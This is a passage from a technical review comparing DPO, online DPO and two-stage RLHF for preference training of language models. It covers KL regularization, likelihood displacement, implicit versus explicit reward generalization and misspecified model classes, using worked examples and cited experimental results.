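HyPO improved both measures at both sizes. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for general chat, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On the MT-Bench chat benchmark, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

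These KLs are large. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length, a KL of 49 means that the policy makes each token it writes about 2.5 times as likely as the reference does, on geometric average, and the whole summary about 10²¹ times as likely. A worst-case coverage bound with a constant of that size is useless, so the theorem can at most suggest why HyPO helped. The experiment does show that DPO's policy moves further from the reference than its level of quality requires.

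### How much of the gap does this explain?

Swamy and colleagues accept that weaker regularization contributes to the disadvantage of offline methods, but give several reasons to think it is not the whole explanation. One is that HyPO, which restores the KL penalty missing from DPO, still has lower win rates on TL;DR than another group reported for PPO, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. If the missing penalty were DPO's only problem, restoring it should have closed the gap. This is good evidence that something else matters, although PPO differs from HyPO in more than its penalty.

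Another objection is that some methods, such as SimPO, do well on several benchmarks with no reference policy in the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good policy needs an explicit penalty for leaving its reference. But benchmarks measure wins and usually not the KL, so the objection is weaker if success means a high regularized value. A short training run with small steps may also keep the policy fairly close to its starting point without a penalty.

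Swamy and colleagues also point to tasks where online methods still win even though staying near the reference is of little use. In their own TL;DR experiments, online DPO did better than offline DPO with the same loss and the same form of regularization. The effect of that regularization may still have differed, because the formula acts only on the responses in the training pairs. Online DPO's pairs came from its reference policy, whereas the human comparisons for offline DPO came from a variety of other policies. The coverage theorems assume that the reference generated the data, and only the online runs met that condition.

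Some evidence also suggests that the usual penalty can be too strict. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that PPO confines the policy to responses that are likely under both the initial model and the current one, and that this region shrinks as the two diverge. They split the KL penalty, giving a share α to the initial model and the rest to the current policy. On a helpfulness task judged by a large Qwen model, ordinary PPO beat the initial model 80.9% of the time, and the version with the split penalty beat it 88.4% of the time.

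Part of such a gain could come from a weaker penalty. Once training settles, the current policy and the new one are the same, so the second KL is zero and the final optimum is the ordinary one with αβ in place of β. However, He and colleagues also report higher reward at the same KL from the initial model, which a smaller β alone would not produce if both methods reached their optima. Their change seems to have helped PPO get closer to an optimum that was already attainable with the original penalty.

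## What happens to responses outside the data

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference, but many responses could still gain probability within that limit. Which ones do matters for DPO, because training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain what the pair loses, and those responses may not appear in any comparison.

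### Why the winner can lose probability

With the reference fixed, the DPO loss for a pair depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Suppose both probabilities start at 10%, their values under the reference, and β is 0.1. Training could raise the winner to 19.8% and lower the loser to 0.198%. It could also lower both, the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.01%. Both changes make the ratio 100, so both reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. But in the second case, 19% of the total probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

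Which of these happens depends on how the model is built. If each response has its own score, a gradient step on one pair raises the winner's score by some small δ and lowers the loser's by δ. The winner's log-probability then changes by about δ(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), which is always positive. So when training uses a single pair, the winner can lose probability only if responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network. With many pairs, a response that wins some comparisons and loses others can lose probability even if responses share no parameters.

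### An unseen response that DPO gets right

Shared parameters can help a policy improve even when both compared responses lose probability, as Song and colleagues show in Example 6.1 of their paper. The example has three responses with two features each, and the data include only comparisons of y₁ with y₂. The policy is proportional to e^(w·φ(y)), where φ(y) is the feature vector and w the trainable weights. The true reward is linear in the same features.

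| Response | Features | In the data? | True reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | Yes | 5.5 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | No | 10 | 33.3% | 98.9% |

The paper gives the reward weights as (10, 1), but these would make y₃ the worst response and contradict the result it describes, so the table uses (1, 10). The table's probabilities and the calculations below are not from the paper.

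With unlimited labels, DPO learns that y₂ has a reward 4.5 higher than y₁. Going from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by (−½, ½). Going from y₁ to y₃ changes them by (−1, 1), which is the same direction and twice as far, so if the reward is linear, it must be 9 higher for y₃ than for y₁. The comparisons therefore determine the reward of y₃ even though they do not include it. However, any error in the first difference doubles in the second. If the first is estimated from the data as 4 instead of 4.5, the policy implies that the second is 8 instead of 9.

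The winner's probability falls for every β. With a = 4.5/β, the optimal policy gives the winner, y₂, a probability of 1/(1 + e^a + e^(−a)), which is always less than a third. Song and colleagues conclude that this fall is desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the model can extrapolate to better ones.

The data satisfy a version of global coverage that uses features. Let Σ be the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the data. The condition requires the average of φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) to stay below a fixed bound under every policy. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, this quantity is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃, so its average is at most 10 under any policy. The ordinary probability ratio for y₃ would be infinite because y₃ never appears in the data.

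This extrapolation relies on the inductive bias that the reward is linear in these features. If the true reward of y₃ were −10, the comparisons of y₁ with y₂ would be the same, and DPO would still put 98.9% of the probability on y₃. Two-stage RLHF with a linear reward model would too, because the two losses coincide for policies of this kind. The example therefore shows how DPO can extrapolate, but it doesn't show that either method is better.

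Song and colleagues also simulated a larger case with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 10,000 labelled pairs from 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the unseen best response.

### The tabular case

If responses share no features, the labels don't show how good an unseen response is. Song and colleagues tested this case with 500 responses, each with an independent score and a true reward drawn at random between −10 and 10. The training data contained 10,000 pairs that covered only half the responses. During DPO training, the average probability of the other half rose, although those responses were no better on average than the ones in the data.

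This rise can't come from the labels, and a short calculation suggests that it isn't a general property of DPO either. Suppose all scores start at zero and the policy is their softmax. Every step raises one seen response's score and lowers another's by the same amount, so the seen scores always average zero. Because the exponential function is convex, their exponentials average at least 1. The unseen responses' scores stay at zero, so their exponentials stay at 1, and their total share starts at 50% and can't rise above it. The increase in the experiment must therefore depend on some other detail, such as an unequal starting policy or a different way of turning scores into probabilities.

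### When the probability goes to the wrong responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment uses single-token responses to one prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on "No", they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was benign because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

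A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying two vectors: a hidden vector h, which represents the text so far, and a vector W_z belonging to the token z. Changing h to favor the winner w over the loser l moves it in the direction W_w − W_l. The score of every other token z then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\ W_w-W_l\rangle,$$

and z gains probability if its change is larger than the average over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. The winner itself loses if its change is below that average. This is more likely when W_w and W_l point in similar directions.

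The geometry can be the same as in Song and colleagues' example. Suppose, for illustration, that "Never", "No" and "Yes" have the vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so that "No" lies halfway between the other two. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction (−½, ½), which lowers the score of "Never", leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes". If this is the only label and it is unanimous, training keeps moving h in this direction, so "Yes" eventually takes nearly all the probability. Extrapolation found the best response in the linear example, but here it leads to the opposite of the intended answer because the vector from the losing response to the winning one doesn't point toward what the rater wanted.

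The theorems behind this account rest on the restrictive assumptions that every hidden vector is a free parameter, rather than the output of a network, and that gradient steps are infinitely small. The main results also assume a single training pair. They give the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes at a given moment, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that for long responses it is hard to determine which other responses will gain probability.

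For long responses they derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors along the winner and the loser. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The derivation of the CHES score sets some coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice. The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback preference dataset by CHES score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in subsets with low scores. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted these changes.

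They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and refusals counted as better than compliance. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, as with "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

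The responses in these pairs came from the same model that DPO then trained. Drawing the data from the reference policy, as the coverage theorems assume, is therefore not enough to prevent displacement. The experiment did not include two-stage RLHF. Unlike offline DPO, RLHF scores the policy's new answers during training, so if the policy starts to comply with unsafe requests, the reward model can in principle give those answers low scores. This helps only if the reward model ranks such answers correctly.

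### Do explicit reward models rank new responses better?

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can both rank a pair of responses, the policy through its implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model on the same data, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The training sets were UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The researchers measured each model's accuracy, the share of unseen pairs it ranked as the labeller did, on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets.

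Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a similar comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished two kinds of shift. In a token-level shift, the words change but the meaning stays much the same, as when GPT-4.1 paraphrases the responses or translates them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, the subject changes, for instance from general chat to mathematics and code.

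| Experiment | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, average of nine model–dataset combinations | Same dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| | Other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Razin and colleagues, trained on UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Razin and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
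| | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Lin and colleagues found a modest but consistent advantage for explicit models on other datasets, averaging 3 percentage points over all their shifted tests, with a maximum of 7. But when they trained Gemma-2B on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was better on UltraFeedback (67.0% versus 66.2%) and on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench (60.1% versus 56.3%).

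The two papers report conflicting results on mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found nearly the reverse on a partly overlapping set of tests. They also found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback, where Lin and colleagues' largest gap was under 3. The papers used different base models, and training settings probably matter as well, so the choice of method alone does not seem to determine the size of an explicit model's advantage.

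### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues explain the token-level results by comparing what a training step does to the score of a new response. An explicit reward model computes its score as ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the hidden vector after the full response and u is a trainable vector. If training changes only u, a step on one pair changes the new response's score in proportion to

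$$\langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\ h_w-h_l\rangle.$$

The formula for an explicit reward depends on responses only through their hidden vectors, so a paraphrase of the winner gains reward if its hidden vector is close to the winner's. The formula for an implicit reward also contains coefficients that depend on whether the two responses use the same tokens, and these can make the paraphrase lose reward instead.

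Their Theorem 2 gives an extreme case. It assumes that hidden vectors stay fixed, training responses are one token long, both models can fit the training data, and the learning rate is small. The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs in which neither token appeared in training, however long training lasts. As in the tabular case, the implicit rewards of two unseen tokens stay equal, because a step on a pair changes only the vectors of the two tokens in it. The explicit model has a single vector u for all responses, and it eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training data ranks correctly.

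This positive result holds only if the same direction in the space of pretrained hidden vectors separates good from bad responses for both familiar and unfamiliar wording. Otherwise, the explicit model could also perform at or below chance.

Theorem 2 also seems to conflict with *Unintentional Unalignment*, where unseen tokens can gain almost all the probability. They differ because the earlier theorems let training move the hidden vector, which changes every token's score at once, while Theorem 2 holds it fixed. Real training moves the hidden vector along with the other parameters, as did an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They trained models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit models ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly and implicit ones about 2%. Training had mostly reversed the implicit ranking, which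 looks more like displacement than like the 50% accuracy in Theorem 2.

### Validation likelihood and best-of-N

An implicit reward differs from an ordinary reward model in that it sums over tokens and uses a reference policy. To separate these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the TL;DR comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The "global" model was an ordinary reward model. The "local" model summed the policy's token log-probabilities without a reference policy. The third was DPO's implicit reward, which includes the reference policy.

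On held-out comparisons over three training seeds, the global model had the best likelihood, followed by the local model and then DPO's reward. So scoring by token probabilities lowers the likelihood, and including the reference lowers it further. But likelihood also depends on the scale of the scores, and a model can rank pairs correctly while being too confident or not confident enough.

Swamy and colleagues' other test, best-of-N selection, depends only on how a model ranks responses. It samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. They sampled from either the fine-tuned policy or the offline DPO policy, and GPT-4o judged the selected summaries. As N grew, the three kinds of model ranked in the same order as on validation likelihood, so the likelihood result was unlikely to be due only to the scale of the scores.

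Swamy and colleagues think better generalization to new responses only partly explains why online training works better. The explicit model is already better than the implicit one on responses like those in the training data, even though both models have the same starting point and the same labels. They suspect this is because rewards are simpler to learn than policies.

### Explicit models lose accuracy too

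In two-stage RLHF, the reward model scores responses from a policy that is moving away from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects to PPO on the grounds that the reward model may be less accurate on such responses.

The accuracy figures support this concern. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models lost an average of 10 percentage points of accuracy on other datasets, where they beat implicit models by only about 3 points. Razin and colleagues' explicit models fell from 75% to 67% when only the wording changed, and those trained on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code. Reinforcement learning also favors responses that the reward model overrates, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can make the reward model look better than it is.

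Even a small advantage in ranking responses can improve the trained policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, using either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward to choose the training pairs. Both runs started from a DPO policy with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The explicit model raised it to 13.9% and the implicit reward to 11.1%. The procedure was otherwise the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the explicit model's better ranking helped.

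### Training on responses and prompts without labels

*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) examines whether a policy benefits from its reward model's ability to generalize. It compares DPO with reward-model-based policy optimization (RMB-PO), which corresponds to two-stage RLHF, and with RMB-PO+, which adds new prompts that have no preference data. Li and colleagues tested these methods on simulated one-step decision problems, using linear models and neural networks. They concluded that training on data beyond the preference dataset is key to using what the reward model has learned.

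To illustrate how this could work, suppose the responses A, B and C from earlier, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, are available for each of 100 prompts. The data contains unlimited labels comparing A with B on 10 of these prompts. The reward model has one feature, which equals 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C on every prompt. The policy has a separate score for each response to each prompt, so what it learns about one prompt does not carry over to another. At β = 1, the average regularized values are as follows.

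| Training | 10 labelled prompts | 90 other prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RMB-PO | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| RMB-PO+ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

RMB-PO improves on the labelled prompts because the reward model generalizes from the labels to rank C above B. RMB-PO+ applies the same generalization to prompts without labels as well. Neither method adds preference information, consistent with the data-processing inequality. The reward model's single feature builds in an assumption that links the labels to other responses and prompts, and training on sampled responses passes that assumption to the policy.

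The argument therefore holds only if the reward model's assumptions are correct and the policy does not already share them. If the true reward of C were −2, the labels and the trained policies would not change, but RMB-PO+ would have a value of −0.60 on every prompt, compared with 0.10 for the reference policy. If instead the policy used the same feature as the reward model across all prompts, DPO would reach the optimum on every prompt without new samples.

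It is unclear how far real language models meet the second condition, since a policy also shares parameters across prompts. Swamy and colleagues' test of redundant examples, mentioned earlier, was similar to RMB-PO+. They added the prompts from the supervised fine-tuning set, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO but barely improved the win rate. The extra prompts were Reddit posts like the original ones, so the policy may already have generalized to them. The result therefore does not rule out a larger benefit on prompts of a different kind.

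## When the models cannot represent the true reward or policy

The advantage of RMB-PO+ depended on what its reward model and its policy could each represent. Shi and colleagues isolate that dependence by assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, so a method can fail only because a model class leaves out the true reward or the optimal policy. They score methods by regularized value. If both classes are adequate, two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum, as an earlier section showed, but the other cases are more complicated.

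### One restriction, placed in different models

Most of the proofs use variants of one small example. It has three responses, equally likely under the reference, and the features of y₃ lie exactly halfway between those of y₁ and y₂. A linear model therefore has to score y₃ halfway between the other two, whatever the labels are. A policy with this restriction has one adjustable number, x, here between −4 and 4:

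$$\pi_x(y_1),\ \pi_x(y_2),\ \pi_x(y_3)\ \propto\ e^{x/2},\ e^{-x/2},\ 1.$$

At x = 0 the policy is the reference policy. At x = 4 it produces y₁ 87% of the time, y₂ 1.6% and y₃ 12%. The table gives regularized values at β = 1. The constructions come from the paper, but the values in the table do not.

| Restricted model | True rewards | Two-stage RLHF | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Best of all policies |
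|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12, 12, 0 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Policy only | 12, 12, 0 | 9.93 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Reward model only | 12, 12, 0 | 8.00 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Both, in the same way | 24, 12, 0 | 15.60 | 15.60 | 20.34 | 22.90 |

When only the policy class is inadequate, RLHF is never worse than DPO and is sometimes strictly better (Proposition 3). In the example, RLHF learns the rewards exactly and then looks for the best policy in the class. The only bad response is y₃, and the policy can make it rare only by favoring one of the good responses, y₁ or y₂, over the other. RLHF therefore gives up one good response and ends at x = 4 or x = −4.

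DPO has to predict win rates with the same policy. In the labels, y₁ and y₂ tie, and each almost always beats y₃. Increasing x improves the prediction for y₁ against y₃, but worsens the one for y₂ against y₃ and breaks the predicted tie between y₁ and y₂. The best fit is x = 0, so DPO returns the reference, which has a value of 8.00. Proposition 4 shows that online DPO can also end up at the reference.

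Proposition 5 instead applies the restriction to the reward model and lets the policy be any distribution. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three responses, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it and it reaches the optimum. Online DPO gives the same answer because DPO's fit is exact for every pair.

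When the reward and policy classes are both inadequate but match each other, RLHF and offline DPO return the same policy (Proposition 6), and online DPO can do better than both (Proposition 7). With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, any x above zero correctly favors y₁ but wrongly ranks y₃ above y₂. In the offline data, comparisons of y₂ with y₃ make up a third of those between different responses, which keeps x from rising past 1.51. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, which produces y₂ and y₃ less often as x rises. Their share of comparisons falls to 13% at x = 1.51 and 1.6% at x = 4, so online DPO reaches x = 4, which gives the best policy in the class.

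Online DPO's advantage here comes from the weight it gives each pair. It learns nothing new about preferences, because unlimited offline data already reveal the win rate of every pair. A model that can fit every pair exactly will do so whatever the weights, but a restricted model has to get some pairs wrong, and the sampling distribution determines how much each error adds to the loss.

RLHF could use the same method. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons to match the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model. It does this only occasionally, because retraining after every policy update would take too much computation. In the example, the first fit gives x = 1.51, a second fit with the new weights gives about 3.4, and a third reaches 4, without new labels.

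### What sampling can and cannot correct

Why, then, does online sampling not help when only the policy is restricted? Write Δr\* for the true reward difference between two responses and Δr̂ for the policy's implicit one. DPO's update and the gradient of the regularized value are

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big],$$

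$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big].$$

The formulas differ in where the pairs come from and in how they measure error. Online DPO samples pairs from π instead of μ, which removes the first difference. But it still measures errors in win rates, while the regularized value depends on errors in reward.

The next table, also not from the paper, shows the effect for rewards of 12, 12 and 0. It starts at x = 4, the RLHF solution, with pairs drawn from the current policy. A positive pull raises x and a negative one lowers it.

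| Pair | Share of pairs | True reward difference | Implicit difference | Pull from win rates | Pull from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | 11.7% | 0 | 4 | −0.057 | −0.47 |
| y₁ and y₃ | 86.7% | 12 | 2 | +0.052 | +4.33 |
| y₂ and y₃ | 1.6% | 12 | −2 | −0.007 | −0.11 |
| Total | | | | −0.012 | +3.75 |

The policy implies that y₁ beats y₃ 88% of the time, when the true figure is almost 100%. This is an error of only 12 percentage points in win rate, but 10 units in reward. For y₁ and y₂, it implies 98% instead of 50%, a much larger error in win rate but a smaller one in reward. Online DPO therefore selects a worse policy to fit the tie. Sampling removed this error when the classes matched, but it cannot do so here because the tied pair includes the response that the policy favors.

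The sampler in Proposition 4 is a more elaborate one called PILAF, which oversamples pairs that the policy considers lopsided. This offsets the flattening of the logistic curve, but the correction works only if the implicit reward differences are already close to the true ones. If they are within δ, and true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues says that online DPO follows the gradient of the regularized value except for relative errors of at most

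$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\,\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}.$$

This is about 5% with R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, but about 43,000 with R_max = 12 and δ = 1, which is too large to guarantee anything. In the example, PILAF raises the share of the tied pair from 12% to 44%, so it pulls x back toward zero more strongly than plain sampling does.

Proposition 4 proves only that online DPO can fail to close the gap, and its example depends on β = 1. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the policy at x = 4 implies a win rate of only 60% for y₁ over y₂, so breaking the tie adds little to the loss. The total pull becomes positive, and online DPO settles at x = 4, as RLHF does, once chance moves it off the exact balance at zero, while offline DPO still returns the reference.

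### When the classes differ and neither is adequate

Each method returns the best permitted policy for the reward it has fitted, explicit or implicit. Which method does better therefore depends on which fitted reward leads to the better policy, and a larger class does not guarantee a better result. Propositions 8 and 9 show that either method can produce the better policy, whether the reward class is the smaller or the larger of the two.

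Some of these wins are nearly accidental. In one construction, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks y₃ above y₂. RLHF still reaches a value of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because the wrong reward happens to move probability away from y₃. In another construction, a more flexible reward model causes RLHF to overshoot and lose to DPO, but only by about 0.000005. Proving that such examples exist does not establish how large or common these differences are in practice.

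### Which case is realistic?

Shi and colleagues argue that a language model's policy class is more likely to miss the optimal policy than a reward class of the same size is to miss the true reward. A reward model only scores finished responses. The optimal policy must choose each token with probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(q\*/β), where q\* summarizes the rewards of every possible continuation. If a token leads to two endings that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 0 and 2, its q\* is 1.43 at β = 1 and 1.93 at β = 0.1. The policy's target therefore depends on β and the reference policy, while the reward model's target does not.

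Early stopping and weight decay also restrict a policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these restrictions can obscure DPO's connection to RLHF even if the network is large enough.

### Pair counts and a proposed repair

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee) describes the same problem using the projection from an earlier section, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If the policy class cannot represent the true reward or policy, the result of the projection depends on these weights.

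Their example uses the same family of policies, with θ = x/2, and sets β to 1. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so y₂ is best.

| Comparisons of y₁–y₂, y₂–y₃, y₁–y₃ | Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Either | AuxDPO (the repair) | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

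When most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO fits that pair by raising y₁, and the restriction then lowers y₂. The policy ends up worse than the reference even though the labels have the correct win rates. But sampling from this reference would produce all three pairs equally often, and with equal counts DPO improves on the reference. The failure therefore occurs only when the pairs come from another source, which is common in practice. The contrast with RLHF also assumes an accurate reward model, and a reward model with the same restriction would make the same mistake.

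The repair, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that different rewards can lead RLHF to the same policy. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, adding a correction δ(y) to the reward leaves RLHF's solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

AuxDPO fits the labels with the implicit reward plus such a correction. In the example, the condition requires equal corrections for y₁ and y₂. Implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 give 1, 2 and 0. These values fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result.

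AuxDPO requires a large β and can fall short of the best policy when β is smaller. At β = 1, the policy of this form with the highest regularized value has θ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.5, about halfway there.

In a large network, with billions of parameters and far fewer training responses, the gradients in the condition will usually be linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies it exactly. The practical version replaces the exact condition with a penalty and adds a term that keeps δ from shrinking to zero, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

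AuxDPO still did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. In tests on smaller models, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only a few parameters were trainable, as one would expect if it corrects for a restricted policy class. None of these tests included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO performs nearly as well as that method.

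### Tests with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They repeated each run with three seeds.

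RLHF did better than DPO with a weak policy and the true reward, but worse with a full policy and a weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak reward model. With a full policy and a full reward model, RLHF's lead grew as the researchers scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4, consistent with Theorem 2.

The DPO runs were online and used exact win probabilities computed from the true reward. The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a squared-error loss on reward differences between the policy's own responses. When RLHF also had the true reward, the two methods differed mainly in whether they measured errors in win rates or in rewards, so the weak-policy result is a fairly clean test of the explanation above.

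The weak-reward result is harder to interpret. DPO had the true reward's win probabilities for every new pair, while RLHF's reward model had learned from a fixed dataset of 9,000 comparisons. Some of DPO's lead may have come from better labels rather than from the frozen layers.

The researchers acknowledge that limited computing power kept their models small and that they did not tune the training settings extensively. They cite larger studies that fit their account, including the original DPO paper, and attribute PPO's worse performance there to a weak reward model. But nobody measured in advance which model class was inadequate in those studies. Since the account allows either method to win, it can be made to fit most results afterwards.

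### If preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry

If pooled preferences form a cycle, even an unrestricted model is misspecified. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes related work that splits misspecification error into representation error and aggregation error, which comes from cycles. A larger network can reduce only the representation error.

RLHF and DPO with matching classes still reach the same result in this case, but that result again depends on how often each pair is compared. In the first section's example, a majority of the three raters prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If comparisons of the first and second are ten times as common as the others, the best fit ranks the first response highest,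 the third next and the second lowest, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

Online sampling changes the counts but cannot remove the cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For these three raters, that policy gives each response a third of the time, but it does not recover their separate preferences. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

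## Is a reward easier to learn than a policy from the same labels?

In the cases from the previous section, Shi and colleagues allowed unlimited comparisons. Real datasets are finite, so a model that could represent the right answer may still fail to learn it. Two-stage RLHF uses the labels to estimate a reward, while DPO uses the same labels to estimate a policy. If the reward is simpler than the policy, RLHF may estimate it more accurately from those labels.

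### What each token's probability depends on

As the previous section noted, a reward model scores only finished responses, while the optimal policy's probability for each token depends on every possible continuation. Let s be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and s∘a the same text with token a added. The policy with the highest regularized value satisfies

$$\pi^*(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

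Here q\*(s, a) is the value of choosing a. If a ends the response, q\* is the true reward. Otherwise it comes from the values one token later:

$$q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'|s\circ a)\,e^{q^*(s\circ a,\,a')/\beta}.$$

Computing q\* for the first token requires working backwards from every possible ending. The result lies between the average reward of those endings under the reference policy and their highest reward, and it moves toward the highest as β falls.

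Suppose each response has two tokens. The first is "bold" or "safe", and the second is "good" or "bad". The reward is 3 for "bold good", 0 for "bold bad", and 2 for either response that starts with "safe". The reference policy starts with "bold" half the time.

| β | Reference probability of "good" after "bold" | q\* of "bold" | q\* of "safe" | Optimal probability of "bold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
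| 1 | 50% | 2.36 | 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.72 | 2 | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.07 | 2 | 28% |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the right probability for "bold" changes with β and with how likely the reference policy is to follow a bold opening with a good token.

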